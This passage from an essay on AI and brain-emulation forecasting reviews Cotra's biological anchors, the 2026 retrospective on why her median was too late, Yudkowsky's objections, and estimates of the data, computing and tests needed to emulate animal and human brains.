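Cotra thought that figure much too low and raised it a thousandfold, to 10^27, partly because existing systems needed far more experience than people do. GPT-3 had been trained on the equivalent of about 100 lifetimes of text, and AlphaStar had played for 10,000 lifetimes. She also expected a transformative model to be ten times the size of a brain. A larger model needs more computation at each training step and more steps, so a tenfold increase in size would raise the training computation about a hundredfold. Babies may also be born with useful expectations about faces, objects and language that a machine would have to learn. Finally, Paul Christiano had briefly compared human technologies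 with their natural counterparts and found that the technologies lagged further behind in production cost than in energy use.

She then ruled out anything below AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP and reduced the probability of everything up to 10^27 FLOP, because companies would probably have built a transformative system already if it took so little computation. This moved the median to 10^28 FLOP.

Her neural-network anchors start instead from a model that runs at 10^16 FLOP/s and has about 3 × 10^14 parameters. She estimated how many practice attempts such a model would need from the way data requirements had grown with the size of earlier models. In simplified form,

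training FLOP = FLOP/s × seconds per attempt × number of attempts.

The length of an attempt, which Cotra calls the horizon, is how long the model has to work before it can learn whether it did well. Predicting the next word takes a moment, while running a company might take years. Her short, medium and long horizons have medians of about 32 seconds, nine hours and one year. For the short horizon, her result implies about 3 × 10^13 attempts:

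10^16 × 32 × (3 × 10^13) ≈ 10^31 FLOP.

The horizon was her largest source of uncertainty, because a model may not need long training attempts to learn long tasks. Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* gives the example of essay writing. A model that has learned to write a good next sentence might produce a whole essay by repeating that step, without training on complete essays.

The evolution anchor estimates the computation needed if engineers had to repeat natural selection. Cotra estimated that animals with neurons had existed for about 10^16 seconds and that about 10^21 were alive at any one time. She assigned each animal 10,000 FLOP/s, the rate she assumed for a tiny worm, because worms vastly outnumber larger animals. The total is 10^41 FLOP.

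| Anchor | Median training FLOP | Cotra's probability |
|---|---|---|
| Human lifetime, after both adjustments | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome, with one parameter per byte of DNA | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^38 | 15% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% was for the possibility that even the evolution anchor was too low.

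### From training cost to a date near 2050

Cotra estimated a date by combining these requirements with forecasts of how much computing a company could afford. The blogger Scott Alexander explains the calculation in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* (2022). A dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, so a training run of 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. Cotra assumed that better algorithms would halve the computing needed every two to three years, and that the price of computing would halve every 2.5 years. She also expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years. In her model, the chance of transformative AI was 10% by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

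When Alexander changed several inputs, the median moved only to about 2065, which made the forecast look more robust than it was. He had assumed slower hardware progress and lower spending, which delayed the date, but also faster algorithmic progress, which partly offset the delay. The model's output changed substantially when forecasters with strong records supplied their own figures for prices, spending and algorithms in a 2022 tournament, according to *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*.

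### How 2026 training runs compare

AI companies rarely publish how much computing their newest models took to train. The research group Epoch AI has estimated about 2 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-4, 5 × 10^25 for GPT-5 and more than 10^26 for GPT-4.5. Training runs have grown about 3.6-fold per year, and at that rate GPT-3's 10^23 would become

10^23 × 3.6^6 ≈ 2 × 10^26 FLOP

after six years. The largest runs of 2026 are therefore probably somewhere between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, or 100 to 1,000 times the unadjusted lifetime anchor. A person still learns many things with far less experience than these models, so Cotra was right not to take 10^24 at face value.

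Cotra calculated her other anchors for 2020 algorithms, so comparing 2026 models with them requires adjusting for algorithmic progress. If algorithms have become three times as efficient each year, 2 × 10^26 FLOP in 2026 achieves as much as about 10^29 would have in 2020. That is ten times the adjusted lifetime anchor, a hundredth of the short-horizon anchor, and one 300,000th of the medium-horizon anchor, which she considered the most likely.

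### The 2026 retrospective

By early 2026 most forecasters expected human-level AI between the late 2020s and the 2040s, and in 2022 Cotra had already moved her median to 2040. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (February 2026), Alexander asked why her original date now looked about twenty years too late. Tom Davidson had made a later version of her model that added the effect of AI speeding up its own development. Alexander relied on John Crox's review of that version, which compared its assumptions with Epoch AI's data and projections.

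| Growth per year | Assumed | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Computing used for training | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Efficiency of algorithms | about 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Both together, or effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

Effective compute therefore grew three times as fast each year as the model assumed. Algorithms account for most of the difference, a factor of about 2.3. The remaining factor of 1.3 came largely from companies running their chips longer on each model, which Cotra and Davidson had left out. Their assumptions about spending and the price of computing were fairly close.

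Small differences in yearly growth have a large effect over 11 or 12 powers of ten. Growing from 10^23 to the medium-horizon anchor would take about 21 years at 3.6-fold per year, until 2041, and 11 years at 10.7-fold, until 2031. Cotra's median was later than both, partly because she expected spending to grow more slowly after 2025. Davidson's model predicted human-level AI in 2030 when Crox put Epoch AI's figures into it.

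Cotra had admitted that she spent less time on algorithms than on any other main part of the forecast. Her main source found that the computing needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers could work directly on a narrow test like image classification but not on a system that didn't exist yet. Later research found faster progress on harder tasks, where more improvements were still available.

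She also treated the rates of progress as fixed numbers. Marius Hobbhahn of the safety group Apollo Research had warned that this made the model too confident. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast.

Alexander concluded that the method was basically good and that one bad input had made its forecast wrong. He was right that growth in computing had driven much of AI's progress, and the corrected model gives a plausible date. But that date hasn't arrived, so its agreement with current opinion is weak evidence that the anchors are right. At the same growth rates, a training requirement a hundred times larger would delay the date by only about two years.

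### Yudkowsky's objection

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on the risks of AI, rejects forecasting human-level AI from when computers will match the brain's computing power. In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021), he points out that the brain uses about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict human-level AI for the year when engineers could supply 20 watts to a computer, because brains and computers use energy so differently. He thinks they use computation just as differently, and that people take the computing comparison seriously only because they know less about how a brain computes than about how it uses energy.

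In his view, the date of human-level AI depends on how much computing is available, how much researchers know, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot available computing on a graph, but not the other two. The brain's computing was enough for the design that evolution found, but it is little guide to how much the design that engineers find will need. He also thought biological estimates would usually be too high, because researchers gain knowledge more often than they lose it and keep finding methods that need less computing.

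The energy comparison goes too far. A larger power supply doesn't by itself make a computer more capable, but more training has improved neural networks fairly predictably, so forecasters have a good reason to track computing. However, that relationship comes from measurements of AI systems and is just as useful without an estimate for the brain. It doesn't show that human-level ability requires 10^28 or 10^34 FLOP of training.

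Yudkowsky also tested Cotra's assumption about algorithms against history. He calculated that it implied only a 50-fold improvement between 2006 and 2021, so researchers using 2006 methods should have been able to match any 2021 system with 50 times the computing. He found this absurd, because in 2006 researchers were only beginning to learn how to train networks with many layers. The criticism was strong, and the assumption did turn out to be wrong. Three-fold improvement per year would compound to 14 million-fold over those 15 years. Even that may be too low, because more computing can't make up for a training method that doesn't work.

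His record on details is more mixed. He gave mixture-of-experts, in which a model uses only some of its parts at a time, as an example of a technique that might make training cheaper, but he didn't expect it to succeed. Many successful models now use it, including DeepSeek's V3. He also made fun of forecasters for always putting human-level AI 30 years away, but Moravec's first forecast put it ten years away.

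Holden Karnofsky, who helped run Open Philanthropy, defended Cotra's work while accepting most of the criticisms he had heard. In Cold Takes' *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he argued that it was mainly useful for setting limits on the date. If the computing in one of the larger anchors was enough, and computing kept getting cheaper, transformative AI would probably arrive this century. Yudkowsky's objection weakens this use less than it weakens the 2052 median, because an upper limit only requires that engineers can do at least as well as the anchor supposes.

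Alexander's retrospective restarted the argument. He wrote that no new paradigm had appeared since 2020 and that progress had been smooth, as Cotra expected. Critics replied that reasoning models, which improve their answers by computing for longer before they respond, were the kind of change Yudkowsky had meant. GPT-5 used only about 2.5 times as much training compute as GPT-4, by Epoch AI's estimates, while each earlier generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. The critics also thought the evolution anchor should have made readers suspicious of the other five. An average of several methods is useful only if each has some connection to the answer, and the number of worms, which the evolution anchor depends on, has no obvious connection to training an AI.

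Others defended Cotra on the first point. They said that extra reasoning had cheaply given AI perhaps two years of progress, but that using much more of it quickly becomes more expensive than hiring people. The disagreement is partly about definitions, because reasoning can be counted as a better algorithm once it has been invented. Cotra's forecast, though, depended on predicting such improvements beforehand.

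One forecaster changed the values in Cotra's spreadsheet soon after it came out and got a median of about 2030. A critic answered that if a method can give 2030 as easily as 2050, its output mostly reflects the opinions of whoever fills it in. That criticism is fair for the published date but less so for the spreadsheet, which made it possible to find the mistaken assumption six years later.

### Whether today's AI supports the low brain estimates

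In February 2026, Alexander described AI systems as close to completing software tasks that take a person a day. By December, they often finished longer tasks and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. A thousand copies of DeepSeek's V3 working together would need only a few times 10^15 FLOP/s. For a growing number of mental tasks, the computing power in the low estimates therefore looks ample.

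Machines have also gained abilities in roughly the order Moravec expected. In 1998 he compared computing power to a flood rising over a landscape. Arithmetic was already under water, chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, and movement, hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. Machines are still much worse than people at many kinds of physical work, such as repairs in an unfamiliar house. Social interaction fits his comparison less well, since chatbots learned to hold friendly conversations before robots learned to do housework.

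These successes provide little evidence about how much computing a brain does. Cotra's figures imply about 10^12 FLOP/s for a mouse brain, and V3 uses about 3 × 10^11 when it produces text at the speed of ordinary speech. At about a third of a mouse brain's processing rate, V3 can write software and discuss tax law, while a mouse can run through undergrowth and find its way home. If similar numbers of operations can support such different abilities, matching a brain's processing rate is a poor predictor of matching its abilities.

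One reason for the mismatch, according to Yudkowsky, is that a program can use long chains of steps that neurons are too slow to follow. AI may therefore match people at many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses, which would leave open whether the brain runs at 10^15 or 10^21 FLOP/s.

Learning remains the largest untested part of the low estimates, because V3's running rate doesn't include any. A new worker can remember a colleague's correction months later and apply it to a different problem. AI systems can imitate this by keeping notes, but keeping notes is not the same as improving a skill with practice, and companies still have to retrain models to make lasting changes to their parameters.

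Forecasters now rely more on measurements of what AI can do than on comparisons with brains, but they still make mistakes. In January 2026, Cotra, who now works at METR, a group that measures how long a task AI can complete, predicted the year's AI progress. Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026) reports that within about two months her forecasts for software engineering already seemed much too conservative. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives forecasts for when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median from late 2029 to mid-2028.

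Future systems could confirm the low estimates but could not easily refute them. A machine running at 10^15 FLOP/s that could do everything a person can, including learning a new job, would show that this rate is enough. But if a machine a thousand times faster couldn't learn the job, the reason might be its software, as it was for the supercomputers that passed Moravec's estimate in the early 2000s.

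## What a brain-scale machine can show about progress

A new machine is evidence that a human-equivalent mind is near only if the machine would be less likely to appear when such a mind is far off. Supercomputers passed Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power without becoming intelligent. Engineers would have built them whether or not anyone knew what software to run, so their arrival was not evidence that such a mind was near. Claims about brain simulations can also mislead. Scientific American's *Another Perspective on Massive Brain Simulations* reports that Henry Markram promised in a 2009 lecture a computer simulation of a human brain within ten years. Simulations with as many neurons as a human brain appeared a few years after that deadline, but none of them thinks.

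### How far a record should move an estimate

Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that researchers will emulate a human brain within 20 years. You then hear that a team has simulated a record number of neurons. To update your estimate, you need to know how likely that news was if emulation is near and how likely it was if emulation is far off.

If the main obstacle is a lack of data about brains, the two probabilities are almost the same. Neuron records come mostly from bigger computers, which governments and companies build for other reasons. You might expect a new record within two years with a probability of 90% if emulation is near and 85% if it isn't. Bayes' rule then gives

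(0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.85) ≈ 0.105,

so your estimate rises from 10% to 10.5%. Other news could move it much more. All the probabilities in this table are made up to illustrate the method.

| News | Probability if emulation is near | Probability if it is far off | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record neuron count, with data as the obstacle | 90% | 85% | 10.5% |
| Record neuron count, with computing as the obstacle | 90% | 30% | 25% |
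| A fly emulation that learns and correctly predicts new experiments | 60% | 10% | 40% |

If you thought there was a one-in-five chance that computing was the real obstacle, the record would raise your estimate to about 12%. The fly emulation would matter more because building it would require solving problems that also stand in the way of a human emulation. If nobody had built one by the time you expected it, your estimate should fall from 10% to about 5%.

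### Computing, scanning and understanding

Emulating a brain requires a large enough computer, a detailed enough scan, and enough knowledge of neurons to turn the scan into a working model. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, assumed that the first human emulation would arrive when the last of these was ready. On that assumption, faster computers bring the date forward only if the computer would have been the last of the three to be ready.

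Sandberg didn't know when any of the three would be ready, so he had a program draw random values for each 100,000 times. In these runs, the required level of detail was usually close to electrophysiology (voltages and currents), and the budget for computing was between $1 million and $1 billion. Serious work on scanning began within the next 30 years and then took about ten years. He allowed a much wider range for understanding neurons, because he saw no good way to predict progress on such an open-ended problem.

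| Last to be ready | Share of successful runs | Likely warning | Spare computing at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing | 56% | long, as emulations of smaller animals would come first | none |
| Scanning | 8% | some, as scans of larger brains appear | possibly a lot, with many copies of a few scanned brains |
| Understanding | 35% | little, as a breakthrough could follow decades of apparent failure | possibly a lot |

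These shares depend heavily on his data. When Sandberg used a different set of historical computer prices, computing was the last obstacle in only 32% of successful runs and understanding in 51%, although the median date moved by just five years. His model is therefore a poor guide to which obstacle will be last, and the consequences of the first emulation depend heavily on that.

### Spare hardware and many fast copies

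*Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Carl Shulman and Sandberg, 2010) works out what would happen if human-level software arrived after the hardware to run it. It starts from the common argument that such software will follow within about two decades once computers as powerful as a brain are cheap. Sandberg's summary of their talk, *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), explains why they doubted this. Hardware had become about a billion times more powerful since 1970, and the number of people in computer science had grown twentyfold, but AI had improved far less. He suggested that progress depended on rare insights and on experiments that have to wait for the results of earlier ones. If so, 10,000 people working for one year probably can't match 1,000 people working for ten.

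If hardware is the last piece needed for human-level AI, the first such AI will take nearly all the computing its builders can afford. They won't be able to run many copies until they get more computers, so its effects will grow gradually. If software is the last piece, hardware will have kept improving for years after it was good enough, so the builders could run many copies at once, or fewer copies at high speed. Sandberg concluded that people who expect human-level AI to arrive late because the software is hard should also expect it to arrive suddenly.

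The same argument applies to brain emulations, as Sandberg points out. Suppose the computing for one emulation costs $1 billion a year when it first becomes possible to buy enough of it, but researchers need another 25 years to learn how neurons work. If the price of computing halves every 2.5 years, it will halve ten times while they wait. The same $1 billion will then run

2^10 ≈ 1,000 emulations.

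In Sandberg's 2014 model, $1 million would buy at most one emulation if computing was the last required technology to arrive. If scanning or understanding arrived last, the same money would typically buy fewer than 1,000 emulations, but in some runs it would buy billions. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those extreme cases.

With spare hardware, it would probably be easier to run more copies of an emulation than to run one faster. Each copy can run on its own set of chips, but a faster emulation also needs faster links between its chips. A late emulation would not necessarily be a surprise. If researchers were waiting for data, outsiders would probably see years of expensive scanning and a series of animal models first, though they might have no warning if the missing piece was a sudden insight.

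### Data as the main obstacle

*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a summary of the most thorough recent review, by Zanichelli and colleagues, says that the main barrier to better models is the lack of more and better experimental data, not hardware or algorithms. The worm is the clearest example. Schons estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could have run about 2,000 simple model neurons, several times as many as the worm has. But the best recordings still cover only about half of its neurons. When the worm is free to move, they cover less than a third, because its head swings so quickly that software loses track of the cells.

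Maps of the wiring are getting cheaper. A 2023 report for the Wellcome Trust, which Schons cites, estimated that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200 million to $300 million, and that correcting the software's tracing of the neurons by hand would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released a tracing program that reduces this manual work about 80-fold. If the saving held for a whole mouse brain, the corrections would cost roughly $90 million to $260 million.

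| | First complete map | Each later map | Cost per neuron for a $1 billion map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | low hundreds of millions of dollars | tens of millions | $10 |
| Human | about $100 billion | tens of billions | 1 cent |

These are Schons's estimates, and they assume that software will soon do almost all of the checking. He got the human figures by multiplying the mouse figures by about 1,000, so they are very rough. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* projects a cost of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would put a human map at $86 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of a human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, more than a million times the memory that a simple model of its synapses would need.

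Recording the activity of neurons is harder still. Optical microscopes can follow a million mouse neurons about 20 times per second, or 2 × 10^7 measurements per second. Schons puts the requirement for a whole brain at 200 measurements per neuron per second:

Mouse: 70 million × 200 = 1.4 × 10^10 per second

H: 86 billion × 200 ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 per second.

The best recordings therefore fall short by a factor of 700 for a mouse and about 860,000 for a person. Recording capacity has grown roughly fivefold per decade. At that rate, closing the gap would take about 40 years for a mouse and 85 for a person. The trend can't continue unaided, however, because light can't penetrate deep enough into a large brain. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore want researchers to study small animals and learn how to predict what a neuron does from its shape, connections and molecules. Researchers could then use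 a map of a dead brain to fill in what they can't record in a living one. No one knows whether this will work.

The case for data as the main obstacle is very strong for worms and flies, but for people it depends on how much detail an emulation needs. With simple neurons, existing supercomputers can already run a network of the right size, though slowly. With neurons as detailed as those in the Allen Institute's mouse cortex model, computing would also be a serious obstacle, and data would remain one because a more detailed model has more numbers to measure. GeekWire quotes a warning that making simulations like the mouse cortex one biologically realistic would take much more experimental data and model building. *On the path toward brain-scale simulations* (Wang and Aimone, 2024) asks whether the brain's complexity will now prove a bigger challenge than its size.

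### Tests from weakest to strongest

Zanichelli and colleagues complain that their field has no standard way to judge a brain model. Six tests, in rough order of strength, would distinguish a good emulation from a machine that is merely large.

| Test | What a pass shows | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold every neuron and synapse | the machine has enough memory | the wiring may be random |
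| Keep running at the speed of life | its processors exchange spikes in time | the spikes may not resemble a brain's |
| Learn through lasting changes to synapses | it can rewrite its synapses as it runs | the learning rule may be wrong |
| Predict neural recordings its builders did not use | its activity resembles a real brain's | it may get the activity right for the wrong reasons |
| Predict what happens when someone silences or activates neurons | its causes and effects resemble a real brain's | the experiments may cover only a few circuits |
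| Behave like the animal in new situations and over long periods | its parts work together | other software may do some of the work |

The human-sized simulations have passed little more than the capacity test, and CerebroSim passed it by regenerating its synapses instead of storing them. Hala Point can run faster than real time, but it has far too few synapses to simulate a human brain.

The best data for testing predictions of neural activity come from a young zebrafish. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded about 70,000 of its neurons while it performed tasks, then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. They published the recordings in 2025 as a benchmark called ZAPBench, in which a model must predict the fish's later neural activity from its earlier activity. A purely statistical program might do this well without learning which neurons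 affect which. Once the team finishes mapping the brain's wiring from the microscope images, the map could help researchers check whether a model has learned this.

Shiu's model of the fly brain has done best at predicting the results of interventions. It matched 91% of 164 experimental results, including some from silencing or activating particular neurons. His team had adjusted only one number, the overall strength of the synapses, to make a neuron that extends the fly's mouthparts respond realistically to sugar. With so little to adjust, they could hardly have fitted the other results by accident. But no neuron in the model fires until something stimulates it, and inhibition can't reduce the firing of a neuron that is already silent. The model may therefore miss much of what inhibition does in a living fly, where many neurons are active all the time.

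Researchers can also use interventions to build a model. Benjamin Cowley and colleagues silenced 23 types of visual neuron in male flies, one type at a time, and filmed the flies courting females. They trained an artificial network on the males' behaviour, switching off the matching part of the network for each type they had silenced. The network's activity correlated with recordings from real neurons at 0.35, although it was not trained on any such recordings. The match is modest, but it suggests that researchers can learn more about how a brain works from behaviour when they also interfere with the brain.

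Behaviour is the strongest test of a brain model because it depends on everything else, but only if the model produces the behaviour itself. A trained controller can make a simulated fly walk even with a worm's wiring, and a chatbot can hold a conversation without resembling a brain. Zanichelli and colleagues suggest grading models by whether they can handle situations unlike those used to build them, and by whether they keep learning for seconds, days or years.

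### What counts as a minimal brain emulation

Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the website for their review, list what a model needs before they will call it an emulation at all:

- approximately all of the brain's neurons
- an accurate map of the connections, down to individual synapses
- different types of cell
- neurons at least as detailed as point neurons, such as leaky integrate-and-fire neurons
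- time steps short enough to capture spikes.

They define a whole brain as at least 95% of the neurons across 95% of the volume, although the full text of their review sets the threshold at 90% of the neurons. Fudan's model and CerebroSim both have enough neurons but do not meet the requirement for a map. Shiu's model comes much closer, with about 127,400 of the fly's 140,000 neurons, or 91%, which meets the 90% threshold but not the 95% one. It also makes few distinctions between cell types beyond whether they excite or inhibit other cells.

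A model that met all five conditions could still be inaccurate, and it would not have to be able to learn, since plasticity isn't one of the conditions. In his own essay, Schons argues that any viable emulation must also include plasticity, some cells other than neurons, and chemical systems such as hormones. No existing model has all of these.

### Forecasts of brain emulation

Sandberg's median date for a human emulation was 2064. Half of the successful runs fell between 2053 and 2080, and only 2.4% fell before 2040. These figures leave out the 20% of runs in which computers never became powerful enough. If those runs are counted as failures, emulation doesn't become more likely than not until around 2070.

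The two later forecasts in this table also give dates for animals.

| Forecast | Small animals | Mouse | Human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg, 2014 | none given | none given | 2064 |
| Survey of neuroscientists, 2024 | worm, 2045 | 2065 | 2125 |
| Schons, 2026 | fly or young zebrafish, 2029–2034 | 2030s | late 2040s |

The survey dates are medians from *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025), a survey of 312 neuroscientists. Fewer than one in ten of those contacted responded, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject. Schons's dates are optimistic and depend on success with smaller animals and on funding of about $1 billion for the mouse and tens of billions for the human. He says the mouse could easily take ten years longer and the human 20 to 50. An Allen Institute article from May 2026 gives similar dates, but it describes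 the review that Schons led, so it isn't a separate forecast.

Part of the disagreement is probably about the goal. Schons expects the first human emulation to combine data from many brains, so it wouldn't have any particular person's memories. The survey was mainly about whether memories could be recovered from a preserved brain. Its typical respondent gave about a 40% chance that an emulation could, even in theory, be made from such a brain.

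Sandberg and Schons also expect different obstacles. Sandberg assumed that an emulation would probably need detailed neurons, and he took his computing requirements from the 2008 ladder, whose figure for electrophysiology seems to be ten times too high. Correcting it would make his date earlier, but only in the runs where computing was the last requirement to be met. He described his inputs as his own guesses and advised readers to take the results "with a great deal of salt". Schons assumes much simpler neurons, so his date depends mostly on data. Whole-brain recordings of people are perhaps 85 years away on current trends, so his forecast requires researchers to find a way to infer activity from structure. It also requires brain maps to get cheaper, because his budget for the whole human emulation is less than the $100 billion he estimates a first human map would cost at today's prices.

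The forecasts for small animals will be the first that anyone can check. Schons expects a convincing emulation of a fly or young zebrafish by 2034, while the neuroscientists' median forecast for the much simpler worm is more than a decade later. A fly emulation that learned and passed the tests of intervention by 2034 would be a good reason to move the survey's date for humans much earlier, but another simulation of 86 billion randomly connected neurons would not.
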